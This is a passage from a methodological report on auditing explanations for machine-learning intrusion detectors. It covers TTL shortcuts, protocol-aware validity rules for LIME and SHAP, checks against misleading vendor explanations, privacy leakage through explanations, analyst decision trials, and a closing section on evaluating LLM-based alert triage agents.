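- **Where the values come from.** The data derive from UNSW-NB15, which, according to *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019), came from a traffic generator in a small emulated network over 31 hours. The auditor needs to know which machines sent the attacks, what TTL they started with, and whether any machine sent both kinds of traffic.
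- **Whether TTL could reveal this attack.** It sometimes can. *Carrier-Grade Anomaly Detection Using Time-to-Live Header Information* (2016) uses it to detect anomalies and cites work on hop-count filtering, which discards packets whose TTL does not fit the distance to their supposed sender. That makes sense for forged addresses but not for, say, a password attack from a real one.
- **Whether the verdict depends on it.** XSEC's masks alone don't show this, so the auditor should take flagged flows with a TTL of 254, change the value to 31, adjust the maximum TTL to match, and count how many pass. An attacker can make the same change, since the sender chooses the starting value.
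- **What happens without it on another network.** The XSEC study tested only on a random fifth of the same data.

Atif and Ali (2026) provide much of the missing evidence in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, using what appears to be the same version of the dataset. They report that different machines generated the harmless and malicious traffic, so a model can use TTL to recognise the machine. They trained XGBoost on these data, removed suspicious features in stages, and tested it on traffic from a Canadian institute described by the same features.

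| Features deleted | F1, same dataset | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% |
| Also four packet-length features | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Also TCP flags and two window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% |

Deleting TTL alone would therefore not have made XGBoost usable elsewhere, and the same may well be true of XSEC. The second stage slightly worsened the results, so an auditor who deleted one group of features at a time and stopped at the first disappointing result would have drawn the wrong conclusion. These effects were not visible in the score on the original dataset.

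The final F1 of 0.81 also implies a high false positive rate. Half of the test flows were attacks and the detector missed 13% of them, so an F1 of 0.81 means it flagged about 27% of the benign flows. If 0.1% of a million flows were attacks, that rate would produce roughly 275,000 false alarms. The F1 is probably a little optimistic too, because Atif and Ali used the results on the second network to choose which features to delete. A fair estimate would need a third network.

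The combined evidence makes it very likely that TTL is a shortcut in XSEC's data. How much XSEC depends on it is still unknown, because nobody has published a test that changes only TTL.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

TTL is easy to catch because it has a name, appears at the top of the list, and is known by network engineers to have little to do with most attacks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artifacts in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tried three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, a search for human concepts inside the model, and a ranking of the training examples behind a verdict. None was effective when the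 user did not know the artifact in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

They also found that feature attributions sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact when it did not. An auditor who deletes every feature that looks odd in an explanation may therefore discard useful evidence to fix a flaw the detector doesn't have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares explanations from models trained with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. This is useful for comparing explanation methods in a laboratory, but an auditor rarely has a model trained without the shortcut. Training one would require already knowing about the shortcut the audit is meant to find.

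In security data, the equivalent of a blurred background is a flaw that slightly changes many features. Suppose all the attacking machines had a slower network link than the harmless ones. The gaps between packets, the length of each connection and the packets per second would then all differ between attack and harmless traffic. An expert who sees these features in an explanation will probably approve each of them, because real attacks change them too. Atif and Ali had this problem with packet lengths, which can reflect either the attack or the equipment. They could not tell which by looking at one feature at a time.

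Other checks can catch what the expert overlooks even with better explanations. One is to measure how well each feature predicts the label by itself. Atif and Ali did this with a single threshold per feature and investigated every feature with an F1 above 0.90. The test takes seconds and needs no explanation method, but it misses shortcuts that depend on several features together.

Another check is to train a model on only the harmless items to predict which machine or site each came from. If the model succeeds, the features identify the source, and a detector could exploit this wherever attacks and harmless traffic have different sources. Success doesn't prove that the detector does so, but it is a reason for the auditor to split the data by source, so that no machine contributes to both training and testing. It is better still to collect data in which every machine sends both kinds of traffic,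 because then the machine's identity doesn't reveal the label.

The organisation can also test the audit with a design borrowed from Adebayo and colleagues. Someone outside the audit team makes ten copies of the training data, plants a different artifact in six of them and trains a detector on each copy. Some artifacts should be obvious, such as a fixed TTL for all attacks, and others should shift several timing features slightly. The auditors then examine all ten detectors without knowing which were trained on altered data. If they find only two of the six artifacts, or object to three of the four detectors trained on unaltered data, their approval of the real detector is very weak evidence that it doesn't rely on artifacts.

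## Checking explanations under invalid and hostile inputs

The search for shortcuts and the fidelity tests both depend on running a detector on altered inputs. In network data, many alterations produce traffic that cannot exist. For example, UDP, the protocol that carries most address lookups, has no SYN flag, unlike TCP. A table of flows still has a SYN column, which is 0 for every UDP flow. The usual version of LIME for tables adds random noise to the columns, so it can give a UDP flow SYN flags, and the detector scores this impossible row like any other.

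*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such scores as extrapolation, because the model never saw similar inputs in training. Two detectors can therefore agree on all real traffic and still disagree about impossible traffic. Suppose both flag a UDP flow because of an unusually large reply, and LIME varies the size of the reply and the SYN flag:

| Large reply | SYN flag | Possible over UDP | Score, detector 1 | Score, detector 2 |
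|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four rows count equally, LIME's linear fit gives detector 1 a coefficient of 0.8 for the large reply and 0 for the SYN flag. For detector 2, it gives 0.4 and −0.4. The coefficients differ only because of the third row. An analyst would conclude that detector 2 raised the alert as much for the missing SYN flag as for the large reply, although no UDP flow has a SYN flag.

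### Rules for valid inputs

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, by El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, tackles this problem with explicit rules for valid inputs. There are four kinds:

- **Permitted values.** Durations and packet counts cannot be negative, and a flow has exactly one protocol.
- **Order.** The largest packet is at least as long as the average packet, which is at least as long as the smallest.
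- **Protocol.** Fields that only TCP uses are zero in any other flow.
- **Derived values.** If the table stores the range of packet lengths, it equals the maximum minus the minimum.

A repair program applies the rules to an altered flow before the detector sees it. For example, LIME might produce a UDP flow with three SYN flags, packets of 60 to 900 bytes and a stored packet-size range of 700 bytes. The program would set the SYN flag count to zero and the range to 840.

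A flow that obeys every rule may still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two stricter standards, which they did not test. The first requires the combination of values to be plausible given a sample of real traffic, and the second requires that some actual recording of packets would produce exactly these values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points to methods that use a generative model to keep altered inputs realistic. Someone then has to verify that model too, whereas an engineer can read written rules, although they catch fewer unrealistic inputs.

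The rules should describe all traffic that can reach the detector, including traffic that violates the protocol standards. Attackers sometimes send packets with combinations of TCP flags that no normal program would use, and a rule that repairs these would remove the evidence the detector is supposed to find. Running the rules on a large sample of recorded traffic, including attacks, would reveal this mistake, because real flows in the sample would violate the rules.

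### The valid-query theorem

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two models get the same explanation for an input if they answer every valid query identically and the explanation method sends only valid queries. If the method runs on both models with the same random seed, its first query is the same for both, because it has not yet received any answers. That query is valid, so both models give the same answer. The next query is therefore also the same, and so on until the method stops. It then calculates the same explanation for both models from identical queries and answers.

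In the UDP example, LIME would have given the large reply 0.8 for both detectors if it had used only the first two rows. But if a model's output on even one invalid input can change an explanation, the model's behaviour on valid traffic does not fully determine that explanation.

For methods that use gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, matching scores on valid traffic do not guarantee the same explanation. Suppose one detector ignores the SYN column and an otherwise identical detector adds it to the score. They give every UDP flow the same score because the column is always 0, but the gradient for that column is 0 in the first detector and 1 in the second.

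The theorem applies to fidelity tests too, since replacing the protocol column with its average, for instance, creates a flow that is 70% TCP.

For methods that choose queries at random, the theorem limits the probability that the two models' explanations differ. If the models agree on all valid queries, that probability is at most the share of runs that contain an invalid query. This share can be large even if invalid queries are rare. When one altered copy in 1,000 is invalid, 39% of runs with 500 copies contain at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure the share for any of their methods.

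Like perfect stability, meeting the theorem's conditions doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

### Changes to four explanation methods

The audit adapts four methods to the rules, with different degrees of control over their queries:

| Method | Change | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Takes a protocol from the training data and other discrete values from flows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous values, then repairs the copy | Whether real traffic contains that combination of values |
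| SHAP | Fills in missing features from harmless flows; the sampling version, KernelSHAP, also repairs each result | Queries by TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, which use the harmless flows without repair |
| Integrated Gradients | Starts from a real flow near the detector's threshold, changes the continuous values gradually, then switches the discrete ones in whole steps | Points along the path |
| DeepLIFT | Starts from the same kind of real flow | Some calculations inside the network |

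The new version of Integrated Gradients never evaluates a flow that is half TCP and half UDP, but it can still produce an impossible one. Suppose the baseline is a UDP flow, the alert is a TCP flow with three SYN flags, and the software treats the SYN count as continuous. The path changes the count before the protocol, so it passes through a UDP flow with three SYN flags. Choosing a baseline with the same protocol as the alert would prevent this, and the audit mentions it as a possible addition.

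Repair can also change what a SHAP score measures. When KernelSHAP combines the SYN flags of an alert with the protocol of a harmless UDP flow, the repair program removes the flags. SHAP still counts them as present, even though the detector's input didn't contain them, so part of their score reflects the effect of the repair program.

### What the audit found

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested LIME in 12 settings, combining three types of model with four public datasets. In six of them, standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, giving the same top features in every run, while the protocol-aware version's repeatability averaged only 0.575. The result for standard LIME seems to contradict earlier studies, such as the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, in which it was unstable.

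The other six settings remove much of the contradiction. All the perfect results come from two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Datasets | Standard LIME, average | Protocol-aware LIME, average |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The measure also differs from the overlap used earlier because it divides the number of shared features by the number on either list. Two top-ten lists with seven features in common therefore score 7/13, or 0.54. Standard LIME's average on the last two datasets is about 0.46 when converted to the earlier measure, which matches the average Warnecke and colleagues found on three of their four detectors.

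The audit does not establish why standard LIME was perfectly repeatable on the other two datasets. The detector may have given nearly the same score to all the altered copies. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that if an input is far from the boundary between verdicts, all the copies get the same verdict and the explanation is vacuous. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) also reports that some methods have been criticised for being so stable that they miss the model's local behaviour. An auditor who sees perfect repeatability should check that the random seed really changed between runs, then look at how much the detector's scores varied across the copies.

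The faithfulness results are mixed, and low repeatability doesn't show that the protocol-aware version is better. To test faithfulness, the audit replaced the top features with average values and correlated the fall in the detector's score with the feature scores. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the 12 settings, including all four with a neural network. Four of the five changes were from positive to negative. On average, protocol-aware LIME did worse than standard LIME on the neural network (−0.07 against 0.28) but better on the random forest (0.49 against 0.38).

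However, the test's own replacements can produce impossible flows, and nobody counted how often they did. A negative correlation could therefore come from a bad explanation or from those impossible flows. The result is good evidence that the choice of queries affects the conclusion, but weak evidence about which version of LIME is more faithful.

The audit also altered flows so that the neural network would misclassify them, repaired the flows, and compared the explanations before and after. Protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients changed least, with average similarities of 0.452 and 0.413, compared with −0.023 and 0.212 for their standard versions. A similarity of 1 means the scores kept the same proportions. Protocol-aware LIME and SHAP did slightly worse than their standard versions. These averages are hard to interpret because some of the verdicts changed, and a faithful explanation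 should change when the verdict does.

The researchers did not apply the rules to the altered inputs until the repair step. They did not test adaptive attacks, which would search only among valid flows or target the explanation itself, so the results may overstate how robust the methods are. They also changed LIME's sampling and added repair at the same time, so they could not separate the two effects. They did not publish the exact rules for each dataset, so another team would have to write its own.

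Valid queries also take longer. Protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, versus roughly 0.1 for standard LIME. At 500 alerts a day, that is 14 minutes of computing, which is practical for alerts but not for every flow.

### Checks when someone may want to mislead the verifier

Research has shown that explanations can be separated from the decisions they describe. In *A View on Vulnerabilities*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues warn that weaknesses in explanation methods may affect security and reliability. An auditor therefore has to consider who produced an explanation and what they stood to gain from it.

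*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no single explanation of a verdict is the correct one, so a provider with an interest in the outcome can pick a convenient one even if it calculates them all honestly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that such selection can look exactly like ordinary variation afterwards, and recommends fixing the procedure in advance. Before the audit, the auditor should record the method, its software version, the baseline, the number of altered copies and the random seeds. The auditor should also choose which verdicts to explain.

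**Comparing methods with different access.** The auditor can calculate one explanation from the detector's parameters and another through the interface that handles live traffic, but must first establish that both reach the same model. If the copy supplied for the audit gives a different verdict on 1% of traffic, replaying 1,000 randomly chosen flows from the logs will almost certainly reveal the difference. The auditor can also recalculate the vendor's explanations with the recorded settings. If the method has no random steps, the scores should match apart from rounding.

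Disagreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence of a problem, because it is normal. In the protocol-aware audit, the LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network on one dataset had a correlation of −0.137. The auditor should measure how much the methods usually disagree on a trusted version of the detector, and investigate if they disagree much more on a later version. To settle a specific case, the auditor can use the removal test described earlier for conflicting lists, with valid replacements.

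The software should log every query that the explanation method and the fidelity test send, then check each one against the validity rules. The auditor can then report the share of invalid queries next to the fidelity result. If repairing the invalid queries changes the top features, the original explanation depended on impossible traffic, and the auditor should not use it to support an approval.

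*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) warns that nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the verdict stays the same, which is a good reason to test explanations with small, realistic input changes. The paper describes this problem as unavoidable in post hoc methods, but that is too sweeping, since a linear model has the same weights for every input.

The best way to make realistic changes is to repeat the activity on a test network with, for example, a few milliseconds of extra delay or one packet sent twice. The recording shows how all the features change together. The auditor keeps the pairs of original and altered flows whose scores barely differ and compares their top ten features. Rerunning the explanation method on an unchanged flow shows how much the top ten vary by chance. If the overlap is 0.70 for unchanged flows and 0.68 for altered ones, the alterations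 hardly affect the explanation. If it is 0.98 for unchanged flows and 0.40 for altered ones, either the explanation is fragile or the detector uses different evidence for the two flows. The removal test for conflicting lists can help distinguish these cases.

The explanation program needs the same protection as the detector, because changing either can mislead the analyst. An organisation can store each verdict with a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the explanation code, the baseline and the validity rules. Any later change to one of these files gives a different fingerprint. No one person should be able to change both the files and the stored fingerprints.

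### Proving how the vendor calculated an explanation

Fingerprints help only if the auditor can inspect the files, and a vendor may want to keep its model secret. In ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, the vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is tied to one set of model parameters but doesn't reveal them. With each explanation, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything more about the parameters, that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The vendor and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of altered copies of the input, so the vendor cannot pick them.

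On small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At the average of 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 500 alerts would take nearly ten hours on the researchers' server without parallel processing. Proofs for a realistic detector would probably take much longer. The networks also lost about 1% of their accuracy when the researchers converted them to a number format that the proof software accepts. If a detector's 1% loss consisted entirely of new false alarms, it would raise about 10,000 more per million items.

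A proof of this kind shows that LIME's explanation was calculated correctly, but not that it is faithful. ExpProof draws its altered copies without any validity rules, so a vendor could correctly prove an explanation that depends on impossible traffic. The proof also doesn't show that the committed model was sound. *ZKBoost* (2026) partly addresses this for XGBoost by proving that a model resulted from running the training program on a committed dataset, though the dataset could still contain shortcuts.

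### What explanations reveal

Detailed explanations make all these checks easier, but they can also help an attacker. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations to obtain confidential information about the model, its training data or the input being explained.

Model theft is the most obvious concern for a security control, because an attacker with a good copy can test attacks on it without being noticed. Full gradients reveal the most about the model. In one experiment described in the review, copying a handwritten-digit recognition network to 95% accuracy took ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only the verdict. Larger networks took more queries to copy, and gradients gave a smaller advantage.

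Explanations can also indicate whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters if a company trained its detector on customers' emails. In one setting, an attack correctly identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly identifying 1% of the others, but in several other settings it was close to guessing. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023) reports that explanations based on altered copies of an input resisted this attack better than gradients did, because the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs give the attacker little useful information. Keeping the altered copies valid might therefore reveal more about the training data, although the protocol-aware audit did not test this.

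An explanation can also reveal the input it explains, which is easier to overlook. Several studies reconstructed private values from another person's explanation report, and for linear regression with exact Shapley values the reconstruction can be perfect. If a help desk deletes a blocked email from a ticket but keeps the feature scores, the ticket may still reveal some of what the filter measured in the email, so it needs the same access limits and deletion date as the email.

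Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that covers all three kinds of information. Query limits slow down model copying, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Training methods that protect individual records don't protect a new email or keep the model secret. Results from adding noise to explanations varied widely. In one study, it changed the copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. *DeepLeak* (2026), however, reduced leaks about training records by 46.5% to 95% by clipping, hiding and blurring scores, with an average loss in usefulness of at most 3.3%.

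Access should therefore depend on what each person has to decide. An employee whose email the filter blocked needs a general reason and a way to appeal. An analyst needs to see the main features behind the alerts in their own queue. An auditor needs to see the full scores and run many queries, preferably on a machine the organisation controls and logs. If the analyst's version rounds the scores or hides some features, the organisation should repeat the fidelity tests on that version, because the analyst will rely on it.

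## Testing whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still not help the analyst. Analysts may like an explanation, understand the model better because of it, or make more accurate decisions with it, and each of these must be measured separately. Researchers measure liking with ratings or interviews. They measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model would do with a different input, then checking the predictions against the model's output. They measure decisions by giving people alerts whose true cause is known, then comparing accuracy and time with and without the explanation.

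Good ratings are the easiest of these results to obtain and the weakest evidence. For example, *PROVEX*'s developers relied on their own analysis and feedback from peers to judge that their explanations help analysts. One malware expert whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed would only use explanation methods that ranked the average position of images in a PDF file first, whatever the detector had relied on.

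### What practitioners ask for

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and interviewed 21 people in seven such centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 18 agreed that a person has to take part in the detection and first analysis of possible attacks. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false.

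The interviews showed that most of these alarms are "benign triggers", where the tool works as designed but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that can use the command "drop table" to delete data. A faithful explanation would highlight those two words. The analyst needs to see them, but also needs to know that the customer sells furniture, which isn't in the detector's input, to recognise the alarm as benign. In another case, analysts investigated heavy traffic to an outside company before learning that their customer had just bought it.

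The interviewees complained about unexplained alarms. Some tools give a one-sentence description and keep the detection logic secret, so analysts have to inspect the raw network packets, which doesn't work if the traffic is encrypted. Explainability is one of five qualities that Alahmadi and colleagues recommend for alarms, which should also be reliable, open to the analyst's own questions, rich in context and adaptable to each organisation. Only two of the survey respondents used machine learning tools, so this evidence mostly concerns alarms from written rules.

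For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about machine learning for about an hour each. They described four kinds of explanation to the participants: the most important features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and relevant events in the history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack itself, though nobody mentioned confidence scores for understanding the attack.

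Many participants needed more than a list of features to act on an alert. They wanted to know how it related to earlier events, what damage to expect and which addresses to block. One manager compared a machine learning alert to a car's "check engine" light. But the same manager thought specific instructions were riskier than a general explanation, because a wrong instruction can make the situation worse. Another said a tool's advice might contradict his team's approved procedures.

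Most participants cared first about whether a tool classifies correctly, and above all about false alarms. Explanations were not the main obstacle to adoption. Participants also did not always find written rules easier to understand, because analysts sometimes have to find a rule's author to learn what an alert means. However, these are opinions about sample explanations, and only two of the 18 participants worked as security analysts, while seven were managers.

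*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study by researchers who worked inside a security operations centre. They observed that analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, and that existing tools did little to reduce this work. They therefore built an assistant that collects the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts could use it for the last four months of the study. They chose when to use it and might have kept it for the easy alerts or the hard ones, so comparing tickets with and without the assistant would not show its effect.

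### Testing understanding with a quiz

Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested understanding with a decision tree that makes at most four checks before reaching a verdict. One set of explanations came from a template, which produced a sentence for each check leading to the verdict. The other came from the language model GPT-4, which described the same checks in plain words and added background on why the features matter.

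Ten people, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, then answered questions about changed inputs. A typical question was whether the verdict would have been the same if one value had been much smaller, and people could answer true, false or unsure. On average, they got 17.3 of 25 questions right with the GPT-4 explanations and 12.4 with the template. They also rated the GPT-4 explanations higher for readability and quality, so here people preferred the explanations they understood better. The study reports no significance test, and scores varied a lot between people.

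The template's score is the more surprising result. Guessing true or false at random would get 12.5 right on average. The score may understate what some people understood, since "unsure" counted as wrong. Even so, people apparently learned little about how a very small tree behaves from a complete and faithful account of it, although this is the kind of model they are supposed to be able to read directly.

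An organisation can write such a quiz for its own control. It should get the correct answers by running each altered input through the model, because an altered flow can take a different path through a decision tree and still get the same verdict. But a perfect score only shows that the analyst can predict the model. An analyst who knows which time-to-live value makes the detector raise an alert may still believe the alert when it is false.

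### Experiments on decisions

Analysts often decide correctly without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from its own alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down why, using their usual tools but no AI.

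The analysts classified the case correctly in 60 of 72 answers but gave a valid reason in only 22. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alarms. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one could explain it. The 60 correct answers are less impressive because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who always answered "false alarm" would have been right two-thirds of the time. Neither experience nor confidence predicted whether an analyst gave a valid reason. Many analysts complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the list of the organisation's machines, which suggests that a tool could help just by finding it.

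For an auditor, a note that an analyst confirmed the control's verdict is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the reasons for it. The study also shows that the right answers are hard to establish. Its main table lists a Windows connection check as a false alarm, but the same case is listed as a true alarm in a footnote.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The last style in the table is a confidence display with a written reason that the user can open.

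| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence and optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The differences in accuracy are large, and the gap between the top two styles and the bottom two is statistically significant. However, nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the study can't show that any of these styles is better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, varied the order of the styles but does not report whether every alert appeared with every style. Each person saw only four alerts per style, so a few easy ones could account for part of the gap. Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but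 it comes from a questionnaire about trust. Trust is calibrated when people trust the right verdicts more than the wrong ones, and a single average cannot show that.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) presents an assistant that learns from analysts' earlier investigations which background information to show with an alert. In a trial with 13 non-experts, classification accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. This gives some experimental support to what practitioners told interviewers about context, but it isn't evidence about explanations of why the detector raised an alert.

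*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a larger trial, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each with 25 emails to judge. The first group had the emails in random order and no AI. The second had them in the order of the AI's verdicts, and also saw each verdict, a brief reason and information about the AI's accuracy. The third had the same order as the second but no sign that an AI was involved. Comparing the second and third groups separates the effect of showing the AI's output from the effect of the order, two effects that usually occur together. The trial can't isolate the effect of the reason, because no group saw the verdict without it.

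### When an explanation makes people accept a wrong verdict

Over-reliance means accepting a verdict that the analyst should have rejected. Overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose the control is wrong in a share w of the cases that analysts review, and they can only accept or reject its verdict. Then

accuracy = (1 − w) × (share of right verdicts accepted) + w × (share of wrong verdicts rejected)

Suppose 10% of the control's verdicts are wrong (w = 10%). Without explanations, analysts accept 85% of the right verdicts and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 82.5%. With explanations, they accept 97% of the right verdicts but reject only 10% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 88.3% even though they catch far fewer errors, and it is still below the 90% the control would achieve without analysts.

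One engineer told Mink and colleagues that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Rajhans found that novices sometimes accepted short written reasons uncritically. This is a concern because people read this kind of explanation fastest.

Rajhans recommends showing uncertainty, listing evidence against the verdict, warning when the training data lacked a type of device, and letting analysts change a value to see whether the verdict changes. Participants made more accurate decisions with this last kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, than with written reasons or confidence displays alone, but their workload was also highest. The study didn't include planted errors, so it can't show whether any of these remedies makes people reject more wrong verdicts.

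The organisation can also ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see the control's verdict. This takes longer, but it lets the organisation count how often the explanation turned a wrong judgement into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Rajhans reports the total number of changed decisions, which combines the two counts.

An explanation can only expose an error if something in it looks wrong. If a detector flags a harmless login because of its time-to-live value, a faithful explanation gives the analyst a reason to doubt the alert. But if the detector was reacting to ten failed attempts by an employee who forgot a password, an equally faithful explanation makes the false alarm more convincing.

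### A small trial with wrong explanations

An organisation can test its own explanations with 12 analysts and 60 past alerts in about half a day:

1. Choose 42 alerts that the control judged correctly and 18 that it got wrong, including attacks that it called harmless. Use real errors, because the trial needs the real explanations for them. Two senior analysts should agree on the correct answer for each alert.
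2. Prepare three versions of every alert. All show the control's verdict and the raw evidence. One has no explanation, one has the real explanation, and one has a deliberately wrong explanation of the same length and layout. To make the wrong one, list features that suit the verdict but whose removal hardly changes the detector's score. Leave the evidence itself unaltered.
3. Divide the alerts into three sets of 20, each with 14 right and six wrong verdicts, and the analysts into three groups of four. Rotate the versions so that each group sees every set once, each in a different version. No analyst then sees the same alert twice, and every alert appears in all three versions. Mix the versions in random order.
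4. Record the decision, the time and a one-sentence reason. Afterwards, ask a few quiz questions and ask for a rating, to see whether liking and understanding agree with the decisions.

The analysts should know beforehand that both verdicts and explanations may be wrong, but not how often. They should learn the details afterwards. The results should be anonymous, because some centres already judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, and people behave differently when they think they are being appraised.

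Each version gets 240 decisions, 168 on right verdicts and 72 on wrong ones. The results in this table are invented:

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 143 of 168 (85%) | 151 of 168 (90%) | 148 of 168 (88%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 36 of 72 (50%) | 25 of 72 (35%) | 50 of 72 (69%) |
| Correct decisions | 179 of 240 (75%) | 198 of 240 (83%) | 170 of 240 (71%) |
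| Median time per alert | 150 seconds | 120 seconds | 110 seconds |

With these numbers, the real explanations seem to help, since analysts decide faster and accept fewer wrong verdicts. But analysts decide even faster with the wrong explanations, and then they accept over two-thirds of the control's errors. They evidently read the explanations but can't tell when one is false, so the benefit depends entirely on fidelity. If both kinds of explanation had raised acceptance equally, the analysts would probably have been responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

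The trial contains far more wrong verdicts than analysts would normally see, so their overall accuracy in the trial doesn't apply to daily work. If only 5% of the verdicts were wrong, the formula would give an accuracy of 83% without explanations, 89% with real explanations and 85% with wrong ones. An organisation that measured only accuracy in normal use would conclude that wrong explanations help.

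Twelve analysts are also too few for some of the conclusions. The difference in accepted errors between real and wrong explanations is 35 percentage points, plus or minus about 15, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between real explanations and none is 15 points, plus or minus about 16, so it could be chance. The margins are calculated as if all decisions were independent, so the true margins may be wider. The organisation would need about 160 decisions on wrong verdicts for each version, or roughly 27 analysts, to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

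If real explanations still don't reduce the number of errors analysts accept in the larger trial, the organisation can keep the explanations for auditors and developers and take them off the analyst's screen. The raw evidence and facts about the customer, such as what it sells, are probably a better use of the space.

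## Verifying controls built on language models

In most of these trials, analysts judged explanations that came with a verdict from a separate detector. A triage agent is a language model that can search an organisation's logs, and it takes over the investigation as well as giving a verdict. It explains its verdict in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of feature scores but can be just as wrong about what produced the verdict.

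### How a triage agent works

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on four days of recorded activity. An agent starts with one alert, such as a successful login to a mailbox. It can look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count how often something happened, or look for unusual patterns. After each result, it either searches again or stops. When it stops, it dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst, and writes a justification. Some commercial agents also respond to attacks themselves, within limits the customer sets.

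The current deployment figures are vendors' own claims. In August 2026, SentinelOne said its agent handled more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. The company also said that over a third of eligible customers were running the agent, and that the agent investigated nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reached by hand. The announcement gives no error rate, so these figures don't show how well the agent investigates.

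Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, using five common ways of organising the investigation. With every design, the model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Having the model review its own verdicts increased the number of errors. In one design the review corrected 16 verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

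Their own design, AIDA, uses three copies of the model. The first proposes a verdict, the second challenges it without access to the first's private reasoning, and the third decides, with stricter requirements for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

However, the test data contain a shortcut. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed seven and raised about 12. AIDA's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform where the rule number is a poorer predictor of attacks. On a second recording, with 20 attacks among 337 alerts, it missed one attack and raised two false alarms, which is encouraging, but the sample is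 small.

### Four records of one verdict

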